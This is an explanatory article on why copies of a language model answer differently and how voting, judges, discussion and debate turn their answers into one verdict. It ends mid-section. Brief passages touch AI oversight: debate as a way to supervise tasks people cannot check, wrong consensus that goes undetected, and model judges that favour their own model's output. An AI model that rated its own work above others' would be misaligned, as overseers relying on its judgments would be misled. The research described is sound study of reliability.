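# Can copies of an AI model settle their own disagreements?

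## Why copies of one model disagree, and the ways to settle it

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text piece by piece. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. When a thousand people use the same model at once, the developer's servers run it a thousand times. Each run is called a copy, or instance, of the model, and has its own context, which consists of the instructions, conversation and documents it works from. A single answer from the model is called a sample.

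Copies of a model have the same parameters, yet they often answer the same question differently. Anyone who wants to rely on the model then needs a way to turn several answers into one, called the verdict. Researchers have tried voting, asking a judge, letting the copies discuss, and staging a debate.

Suppose a fisheries agency wants to know why the cod disappeared from a certain bay thirty years ago. The catch records have gaps, and few people measured the water. The agency asks a model ten times. The model gives overfishing as the cause six times, warming water three times and a parasite once. The agency has no independent record of the correct answer, and it cannot repeat those thirty years to test the explanations.

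### Where the differences come from

Part of the disagreement is there by design. To continue a text, the model computes a raw score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

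where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much chance enters. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, work through a toy case. A customer-service system has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 it looks up the order with probability 64%, escalates the case with 20%, asks a clarifying question with 14% and denies the request with 2%. Two copies with exactly these probabilities would take the same step only 47% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the leading option rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 45%. Each token drawn then joins the context for the next one, so a copy whose opening sentence happens to mention trawlers will continue from trawlers.

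Copies can still disagree when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In September 2025 Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arise because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the system, and a change in batch size can change that order and occasionally which token scores highest. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000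 texts were identical, though the model ran more slowly. The fisheries agency could get ten identical answers in the same way, but it would have no better reason to believe them.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's answer, even when the meaning stays the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces and similar noise to six multiple-choice tests. The most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Both models are about a year old, and the researchers ran each version of a prompt only once, so chance may account for some of the changed answers.

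*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) measures disagreement between identical calls separately from disagreement when the answer options are reordered. It asked a model each question four times in identical form and four times with the options rotated. On a set of cybersecurity questions, answers differed across the identical calls for 9.2% of items and across the rotations for 37.4%. That model picks an option without writing any text, so the exact figures may not carry over to chat models, but order affects those as well. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), swapping the presentation order changed the answer in 7% to 19% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 28% to 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, depending on the condition.

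Copies that search the web can soon end up reading different things. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compared five runs of a search agent on each question, measuring overlap as the share of two runs' combined search queries that both runs had made. On BrowseComp, a test built around facts that are hard to find online, overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16 in the third. On two other tests it stayed above 0.54. Even when copies make the same query, they may get different pages. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that the same queries, sent to Google twice at nearly the same moment, returned noticeably different results. By the end of a long task, the copies' reports may have little in common. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's Deep Research agent one cybersecurity prompt ten times. Two reports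 typically shared about one in eight of the organisations, products and other names that either mentioned, and about one in a hundred of the web pages that either cited. The study covered only one system and one prompt, and it did not separate the effects of differences in searching from those of differences in writing.

Different reading does not explain all of the disagreement. In *Ask Again* (2026), pairs of ChatGPT answers that came from the same search query and cited the same sites still scored only 0.82 on average for similarity of their ranked lists, where 1 means identical. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, ran a test with no searching, in which they repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked for the main themes. On a scale from 0 (the same themes every time) to 1 (no theme in common), the lists differed by 0.765.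 When an agent running on the same model could use a stored list of themes, with the comments already sorted under them, the figure dropped to 0.104. Much of the disagreement seems to come from questions that leave the model to choose its own categories. The agency will probably see more of it if it asks for "the main causes" than if it names three causes and asks the model to pick one.

### What each procedure does with six, three and one

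A majority vote returns "overfishing", because more samples gave that answer than any other. Four samples out of ten would have been enough if no other answer had more than three. When the samples are chains of reasoning from one model, researchers call this self-consistency. It is easy to run and takes little compute. Pykälä and Kaski used a vote over three runs of a small model to decide which names in their reports referred to the same thing.

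Someone still has to decide which answers count as the same before counting them. If two of the six samples blamed overfishing of a stock that warm water had already weakened, it is unclear whether that is one answer or two. Bagal and colleagues had this problem with their themes, and used software to match them by similarity of meaning, with a fixed cutoff. A vote also discards the reasons for each answer. If the copy that blamed a parasite had found an old survey of diseased fish, the survey would be discarded when that answer lost the vote.

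A judge reads the candidate answers and the reasons for them, then picks one. The judge can be a person, a different model or another copy of the same model. It may well pick the parasite if the survey is convincing, since it can ignore the count of six against one. This helps only if the judge is good. A fresh copy has the same parameters as the ten that disagreed, so an argument that misled six of them could mislead it too. The order in which it reads the answers may also sway it, and models used as judges tend to rate their own model's output above equally good work from other sources, which is known as self-preference.

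In a discussion, the copies read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. (Many papers call this multi-agent debate, although no copy wins or loses.) The split might move to eight against two and then to ten against none. The survey of diseased fish may have persuaded the other nine copies, or the lone copy may have given way because the other nine disagreed with it. The final tally is unanimous either way, and you can tell which happened only from the record of the exchange. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, a 2024 account of the field, mentions a 2023 paper in which copies that conferred this way gave accurate answers more often.

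From here on, debate means setting two copies against each other before a judge and rewarding each for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018. The agency would have to pick two answers, presumably overfishing and warming water, and assign a copy to each. It would leave out the parasite unless it held another debate, and it would not use the six-to-three count. The agency hopes to gain information, because each copy has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case and show it to a judge who could not have found it alone.

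So the same ten samples could give overfishing, warming water or the parasite as the answer, depending on the procedure. Choosing between procedures requires knowing how often each is right, but a single percentage leaves out most of the information relevant to that choice.

### Measuring reliability

Take a procedure that five copies follow on 100 test questions to which the researchers hold the answers. (The numbers are invented.) The copies all agree on 70 questions and are right on 63 of them. They disagree on the other 30, and the procedure's verdict is right on 12. That gives three measures:

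- how often the verdict is right overall: 75 of 100, or 75%;
- how often it is right when the copies disagreed: 12 of 30, or 40%;
- how often it is right when they all agreed: 63 of 70, or 90%.

If *u* is the share of questions on which the copies agree, overall accuracy is *u* times the accuracy when they agree plus (1 − *u*) times the accuracy when they disagree. Here that is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The agency's cod question belongs with the 30 on which the copies disagree, where accuracy is 40%. Telling the agency that the procedure is "75% accurate" would overstate its accuracy on such a question by nearly a factor of two.

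Suppose a better judge raises the number of correct verdicts from 12 to 18. Overall accuracy rises to 81%, but the copies still get seven questions wrong, because all five gave the same wrong answer and the judge rules only when copies disagree. These errors are also the hardest to notice, since the copies' agreement looks like confirmation.

Consistent answers across repeated runs are not necessarily correct or complete. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt through the same exam five times. Gemini 3 Flash's scores barely changed, but the study warns that a model this steady can still be systematically wrong, for instance by misreading restrictive wording in a question. In *Ask Again*, ChatGPT and Gemini named the buffalo race Kambala first every time the prompt asked for three folk sports from the Indian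 state of Karnataka. Perplexity, another AI search service, gave the same three other sports every time. All three services may be right, as the state has more than three such sports. But a user who asked only one of them, however often, would mostly learn which sports that service tends to name.

The measures also depend on the number of samples. If a model gives its three answers to the cod question with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two samples will match 46% of the time, but ten samples will all match only about 0.6% of the time. An accuracy "when the copies agree" therefore means little without the number of copies. Recording only which runs were right also loses information. *RE-Searcher* (2025) sorts questions into "always right", where every run succeeds, and "random right", where some runs do. The remaining questions, on which no run succeeds, include some where the copies give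 several different wrong answers, which warns of a mistake, and others where they all give the same wrong answer, without any such warning.

### When something outside the copies can check the answer

Disagreement hardly matters when software can check the answers. If ten copies each write a version of a program, a developer can run them all against a set of tests and keep one that passes. If they write proofs in a formal language, proof-checking software accepts the valid ones and rejects the rest. One correct answer is enough, even if the other nine copies agree on a wrong one. However, a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody wrote a test for.

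The cod question cannot be checked this way, and neither can many of the questions that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether a long research plan contains a subtle mistake or whether a model's account of its own behaviour is true. Julian Michael, then a computer scientist at New York University, described the difficulty to Quanta Magazine: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" If people cannot judge the answer, the one the copies settle on may be the best evidence they have, and a wrong consensus could go undetected.

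Procedures for settling disagreements between copies are hard to test because researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers. They try voting, discussion and debate on exam questions, stories and mathematics, and hope that the results carry over to other questions. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to the early debate experiments because they used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, when many real questions have no clear answer. Her objection applies to every accuracy figure for these procedures.

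### Where developers already rely on copies

Code review is the best-documented use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI explain that it is used because AI systems produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's review model reads every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The code generator and the reviewer are part of the same Codex model.

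Anthropic runs a team of agents on nearly all of its own pull requests. The agents look for bugs in parallel, then check their findings to filter out false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't include bugs that every agent missed. A person still decides whether to approve each pull request.

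In training, a copy can grade samples in place of a human, and training then makes the highly graded kind more likely. Copies have also begun to do research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents search in parallel for ways to train faults such as deception out of smaller models. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read each agent's code and approved or rejected it before training began. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults that public benchmarks can score, and contrast them with "hard-to-supervise" tasks, where a human judge's mistakes would let an agent's errors through.

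## Taking a majority vote among samples

In a majority vote, software only counts the copies' answers, and the copies don't read one another's work as they do in those code reviews and research projects. The counting is trivial, but choices in the steps around it can change the verdict.

### Running a vote

Each copy gets the same prompt in a fresh context, at a temperature above zero, and doesn't see the other copies' answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They drew 40 samples per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.

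Software then has to find the final answer in each chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues prompted the model with worked examples that ended with "The answer is", and for arithmetic their program took the first number after those words. Failures at this step can look like disagreement among the samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. Four remained after Althoubi excluded the responses the grading software could not match to an option.

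Some runs end without a usable answer. *Aviary* (2024), a study of AI agents doing scientific tasks, left runs out of the vote if they failed or the agent was unsure. A verdict from ten runs may therefore depend on only three, and anyone relying on it would want to know that.

Whoever counts the votes has to group answers that mean the same thing. That is easy for 0.5 and ½, but on the cod question the grouping can decide the outcome. If two of the six copies that blamed overfishing also mentioned warm water, the agency can count them under overfishing, which wins six to three, or under warming, which wins five to four.

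A voting system also needs a rule for breaking ties. It can pick a tied answer at random, draw one more sample or take whichever tied answer arrived first. Voting between two samples doesn't improve accuracy, because they tie whenever they disagree, and picking one at random is right as often as a single sample. Finally, the system needs a rule for when to stop sampling, either after a fixed number of votes or once the count meets some condition.

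### What voting gains

Wang and colleagues compared their vote with a single chain of reasoning at temperature zero. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with the single chain and 74.4% with a vote among 40 sampled chains. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The single chain subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two of the sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Different mistakes tend to produce different numbers, so the right answer can come first with well under half the votes.

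Those gains have since shrunk, partly because single answers have improved so much. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) reanalysed logs of 10,000 samples per GSM8K question. A single sample from Llama-3-70B, now an old model, was right 93% of the time, and voting raised that to 97%.

Althoubi tested majority voting on eight open models, with eight samples per question. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the four models that reason at length before answering scored 95% to 96% without voting and gained 1.1 points on average with it. The other four scored 84% to 90% and gained 3.5 points. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On AIME, a harder competition where the reasoning models had more room to improve, voting raised their scores by 9.2 points.

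### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury choosing between two options, one of them right. If every juror is right with the same probability *p*, and the votes are independent of one another, a majority of *n* jurors (with *n* odd) is right with probability

*P*ₙ = Σₖ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

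where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. When *p* is above one half, a larger jury does better, and its accuracy approaches 100%. At *p* = 0.7, three jurors are right 78.4% of the time, five 83.7% and eleven 92.2%. When *p* is below one half, a larger jury does worse. Eleven jurors who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority only 25% of the time.

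Samples from a language model fit these conditions badly. Most questions have more than two possible answers, which often makes voting more accurate, because the right answer only needs more votes than any single wrong one. The probability of a right answer also varies greatly between questions, which makes voting less accurate. The samples are independent within any one question but not across a whole test.

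### More votes on one question

For a given question and prompt, the model's parameters and settings determine the probability of each possible answer. Each sample is an independent draw from that distribution. Bay and Yearick checked this using logs with five separate sets of 256 samples for each MATH-500 question. A question's success rate varied between sets barely more than chance would produce, and they estimated the remaining correlation at 0.0007.

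As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the model's probability of producing that answer. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this, calculating each answer's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that end in it.

Take a test of two invented questions. One is a long sum, which the model gets right with probability 0.4, while its slips scatter over six wrong totals with probability 0.1 each. The other is a trick question. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, a tempting wrong one with probability 0.5 and some third answer with probability 0.2. If software breaks ties at random, the vote is right this often (the figures for 40 votes are approximate):

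| Votes | Long sum | Trick question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 47% | 28% | 37% |
| 5 | 60% | 26% | 43% |
| 40 | 99% | 8% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Voting raises the average from 35% to 50%, but it eliminates the chance of a correct answer to the trick question. Anyone who looked only at the last column would miss this loss. The average is slightly higher at 40 votes than in the limit because the chance of getting the sum right has almost stopped rising by then, while the chance of getting the trick question right is still falling.

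*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the general result for any pair of answers. As votes accumulate, the chance that the right answer outpolls a particular wrong one goes to 1 if the right answer is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if the two are equally probable. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) puts a limit on how slowly the bad case can unfold. If the right answer has probability *p* and some wrong answer a higher probability *q*, the vote is right after *N* samples with probability at most

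exp(−*N* (√*q* − √*p*)²)

For the trick question that is 8% at 100 votes and 0.6% at 200. The true figures are lower still, as the table shows.

The number of votes needed to find the model's most probable answer depends mostly on the gap in probability between the top two answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that telling them apart with 95% confidence can take up to about 4 divided by the square of the gap. If the model's probabilities on the cod question are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gap is 0.3 and the estimate is about 44 votes. With a gap of 0.1, it would be 400.

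*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a more cautious guarantee. With *m* possible answers and a gap of *γ*, a vote of *K* samples returns the most probable answer with probability at least 1 − (*m* − 1) exp(−*Kγ*²/2). For the cod question, this guarantee reaches 95% at 82 samples. The agency's ten samples would put overfishing first about 85% of the time. A second batch of ten might well have a different winner, and even with a thousand samples the agency would learn only which answer the model is most likely to give.

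On real tests, accuracy rises with the number of samples and then levels off. In the MATH-500 logs, which came from the small model Llama-3.2-1B, single samples were right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 samples, and the next 192 barely changed it. The right answer appeared among the 256 samples for 88% of the questions, so software that could recognise a right answer would have nearly doubled the score. Only 20% of the questions had the right answer in more than half of their samples. Over half of the vote's successes therefore came from questions on which most samples were wrong but disagreed with one another.

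### Why copies fail on the same questions

Even when draws on a question are independent, copies tend to be wrong on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, so that a sample is right 90% of the time, and half are hard, so that it is right 10% of the time. Overall, a copy is wrong on 50% of questions. But if one copy gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, and the chance that another copy also gets it wrong is 82%, although neither copy influenced the other.

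Let *θ* be the probability of a right sample on a particular question, and *p* its average over the test. The error correlation between two samples is then

*ρ* = Var(*θ*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where Var(*θ*) is the variance of *θ* from question to question. It is zero when every question is equally hard for the model, and 1 when the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest. The easy-and-hard test has a correlation of 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. On the MATH-500 samples Bay and Yearick found 0.40, nearly all of it from differences in difficulty.

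To predict how well a vote will do, one needs the whole spread of *θ* and not just its variance. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a standard assumption, that *θ* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. Its mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*α* + *β* + 1). Putting that variance into the formula for *ρ* gives *ρ* = 1/(*α* + *β* + 1), and therefore

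*α* = *p*(1/*ρ* − 1) and *β* = (1 − *p*)(1/*ρ* − 1)

On a question with a known *θ*, the number of right votes follows the ordinary binomial formula that Condorcet used. Averaging that formula over the beta distribution gives the beta-binomial model:

P(*j* right out of *K*) = C(*K*, *j*) B(*α* + *j*, *β* + *K* − *j*) / B(*α*, *β*)

where B is the beta function. Adding up the cases with *j* above *K*/2 gives the accuracy of the majority.

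If single-vote accuracy and correlation are both 0.7, *α* is 0.3 and *β* is about 0.129. After *a* right votes and *b* wrong ones on a question, the next vote is right with probability (*α* + *a*)/(*α* + *β* + *a* + *b*). The first vote is therefore right with probability 0.70, the second with probability 0.91 if the first was right, and the third with probability 0.947 if the first two were right. All three are right in 60.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 10.1%, counting the three possible orders.

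A majority vote of three samples is therefore right about 70.4% of the time, barely better than one sample. If the votes were independent, the majority would be right 78.4% of the time. All three votes are wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 2.7% if they were independent. Even with an unlimited number of votes, the majority would be right only about 71% of the time, because that is the share of questions on which *θ* is above one half.

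Yang and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on copies that repeatedly judged which of two responses was better. On one set of questions, predictions that assumed independence missed the vote's measured accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the beta-binomial predictions. The smallest AI model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, whereas Condorcet's formula predicted a fall to 43%. Correlation between the votes had removed most of both the harm and the benefit that voting can bring. The test is only partly independent, because the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes whose accuracy they then predicted.

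In this model, a vote is right only if more than half the samples are right. That suits a choice between two responses, but it underestimates how well voting works on questions with many possible answers, such as those in MATH-500. There, the right answer can win with less than half the votes because the wrong votes are split among different answers.

### Effective votes

A shorter formula is common in work on sampling and comes from survey statistics. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them is worth less than interviewing five strangers. In the same way, *n* samples with error correlation *ρ* are worth

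*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Five samples with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.3. As *n* grows, the figure approaches 1/*ρ*, which here is 1.4.

This formula measures how precisely a batch of samples estimates a model's average accuracy, not how good a vote is. It comes from the variance of the vote share, the fraction of a question's samples that are right. In the test with the long sum and the trick question, the two success rates, 0.4 and 0.3, are so close that the correlation is only 0.011, and 40 votes count as 28 effective ones. By this measure the samples are nearly as good as independent, yet the chance that the vote on the trick question is right falls toward zero as samples are added. The formula misses this because the variance depends only on how often samples are right, and the result of a vote also depends on whether the wrong samples agree.

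### Variations on the plain vote

Varying the number of samples does more to save money than to improve verdicts. Software with a budget of ten votes can stop at six to one, because the remaining three votes cannot change the result. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 samples, which brought most of the gain in their tests. In *Aviary*, the largest improvements came within the first four samples, though accuracy kept rising up to 32.

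Bay and Yearick suggest stopping after about as many votes as the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. For the cod question this is 2.2, which is clearly too few. More generally, two answers at 51% and 49% also have an effective number of about 2, but separating them could take 10,000 votes. Stopping early does leave some chance of getting a trick question right, but only because it keeps the randomness of a single sample.

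Another idea is to make the samples more varied by raising the temperature or rewording the prompt. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) argues that there is no systematic reason for this to help a vote. Variety makes the right answer more likely to appear in at least one sample, which is useful with a checker, but it helps a vote only if the right answer becomes more common than every wrong one. Bay and Yearick predict that more varied sampling will raise the level at which voting plateaus. They published a plan for the experiment without running it, so the argument that variety doesn't systematically help a vote is better supported for now.

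When answers are in free text, software can group samples by meaning before counting them. Wang and colleagues noted that voting needs a fixed set of possible answers, but could be extended to open text with a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. The similarity cutoff that Bagal and colleagues applied to their lists of themes is a simple measure of this kind. A model could also compare the answers, but it would then be acting as a judge and would be prone to the same errors as other model judges.

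More work has gone into weighting votes by confidence, in the hope that one copy that is sure of a right answer could outvote two that are guessing. An obvious measure of confidence is the probability that the model gave to its own text. When Wang and colleagues weighted votes by this raw probability, using PaLM-540B on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 59.9%. The probability of a text shrinks with every token, so raw weights favour short answers. Correcting for length brought accuracy back to 74.1%, because the corrected weights were nearly equal.

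Zenn and Geiping (2026) offer an explanation in *When are likely answers right?*. Across the questions in a test, answers that a model gives higher probability are usually right more often. This link largely disappears among several answers to the same question, where the correlations they measured were centred on zero on every test except MATH-500. Probability therefore helps identify the questions a model can handle, but it is usually little help in choosing between answers to the same question, which is what voting requires. In their experiments with Qwen3 models, votes weighted by probability often did worse than unweighted ones.

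Althoubi's test of confidence weighting is the broadest of these. It compared seven weighting methods with the plain vote on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 comparisons in all. The confidence signals included the length of the reasoning, the number of hedging words and the output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. No comparison showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Five did without the correction, but chance alone would be expected to produce about 14. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

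Because so few verdicts differed, the tests could easily have missed a small benefit. A large one seems unlikely, at least with eight samples per question, the only number Althoubi tried. The comparisons also left out methods that discard doubtful samples before voting. *Aviary* discarded such samples, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on two tests, but that gain came from filtering and voting together.

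## How often copies agree on a wrong answer

A vote on the invented trick question fails because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Real tests contain many questions like it, where most or all copies give the same wrong answer.

### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models and compared the accuracy of a vote among all 64 with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because gains of as much as 66 or 70 points on a few questions outweighed the losses on the majority.

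Bahuguna counted a question as harmed if voting lowered accuracy at all. A question where a single sample is right 3% of the time and the vote is never right therefore counts, although nobody could have relied on the model there anyway. Llama was also barely better than guessing, which would score 25%. The result is still unlikely to be a fluke, because Bahuguna predicted in advance that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions, then tested the prediction on 151 questions not used to form it. The figures for those questions were 60.3% and 65.6%.

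Bahuguna tried using agreement among samples to decide which questions to keep out of a full vote. The rule draws eight samples, accepts the leading answer if at least three quarters of them give it, and otherwise holds the full vote. For Qwen, it scored 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for voting on every question. It used about a third fewer samples but didn't identify the harmful votes. Knowing the best number of samples for each question in advance would have given 48.6%, though that figure is a few points too high because Bahuguna chose and scored those numbers on the same samples.

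Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave the letter it was about to write at least 780 million times the probability of the next most likely option. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning had already determined the answer by then.

### When a large majority is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses much more data. As an assignment, 53 people on a graduate computer science course put questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, drawing 50 samples each time and 265,000 in all. The table gives the GPQA results for cases with high agreement, where at least 80% of the GPT-4.1 samples gave the most common answer. The last two rows come from Bahuguna's samples and use a threshold of 75%.

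| Model | Share of cases with high agreement | Leading answer wrong in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but high agreement was a weak sign that its answer was right. Its majority answer was right in 52% of GPQA cases with high agreement, compared with 48% of all GPQA cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Llama's most common answer was right less often when agreement was high than when it was low.

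The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which version of each model they had used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more often than GPT-4.1-mini, and each model's majority answer was right 48% of the time. Bad prompts can't explain all of the original errors, because on 28% of the questions every student who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of the samples right. Ding also shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement was on an option's position in the list. Giving each copy a different order would easily remove that part.

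GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't reason at length before answering, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best current models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. They call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors on which their samples disagreed, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. All nine models are now old, but the comparison suggests that as models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes will be ones that resampling can't reveal.

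Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting errors. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method that measures how widely the samples differ in meaning scored 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary science errors and 0.46 on its self-consistent ones. A drop was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. But these errors were also harder to distinguish from correct answers using the model's own judgment or internal activity. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.76 on ordinary errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.92 and 0.79.

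### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models are trained differently from other models, so a comparison between the two kinds can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning while their parameters stay the same. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, that chance is

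*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose five of eight samples are wrong, and three of the five answer 40 while the other two give different numbers. Then *C* is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five had answered 40.

*C* was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two models on five tests each. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The median rise across the ten comparisons was 0.13. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, and the comparisons aren't fully independent, so the main evidence is that *C* rose every time. A model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and *C* may be higher because those questions have more tempting wrong answers. To check this, Althoubi kept only questions on which the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without.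 *C* still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left.

Reasoning also reduces the share of questions on which a vote can pick a wrong answer. If more than half the samples are right, the right answer wins even if all the wrong samples agree. The questions at risk are those on which fewer than half the samples are right. On average, their share fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it.

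When wrong answers bunch together, a right answer held by a minority of copies is less likely to win the vote. Across the eight models in the study, voting found the right answer on 14.4% of at-risk questions for models without reasoning and 9.8% for models with it, although a difference of that size could be chance. As a rough estimate for 1,000 questions, 369 are at risk without reasoning, and voting gets 53 of them right and 316 wrong. With reasoning, 136 are at risk, and voting gets 13 right and 123 wrong. Reasoning therefore leaves far fewer wrong verdicts, even though voting gets a smaller share of at-risk questions right.

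The share of a model's errors that voting removes can therefore stay the same. Bunching lowers that share, while having fewer questions at risk raises it, because voting reliably corrects the stray mistakes on all the others. These effects happened to balance on MATH-500, so voting removed the same share of errors in both groups of models. They didn't balance on the other four tests, where voting removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for the rest.

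Bahuguna says that nobody knows why agreement between copies fails to warn of wrong answers. Althoubi suggests that reasoning makes the answers bunch together. That can't be the whole explanation, because neither Bahuguna's models nor GPT-4.1 were reasoning models. Even with reasoning switched off, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond matched 65% of the time. They would have matched 33% of the time if the model had spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options.

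### A fixed preference for one wrong answer

Samples could agree on a wrong answer because the model favours that answer on that question, even if each sample is drawn independently. Something else could also make samples in the same batch agree more often than independent draws would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to measure how much of the agreement is explained by the model's preference alone.

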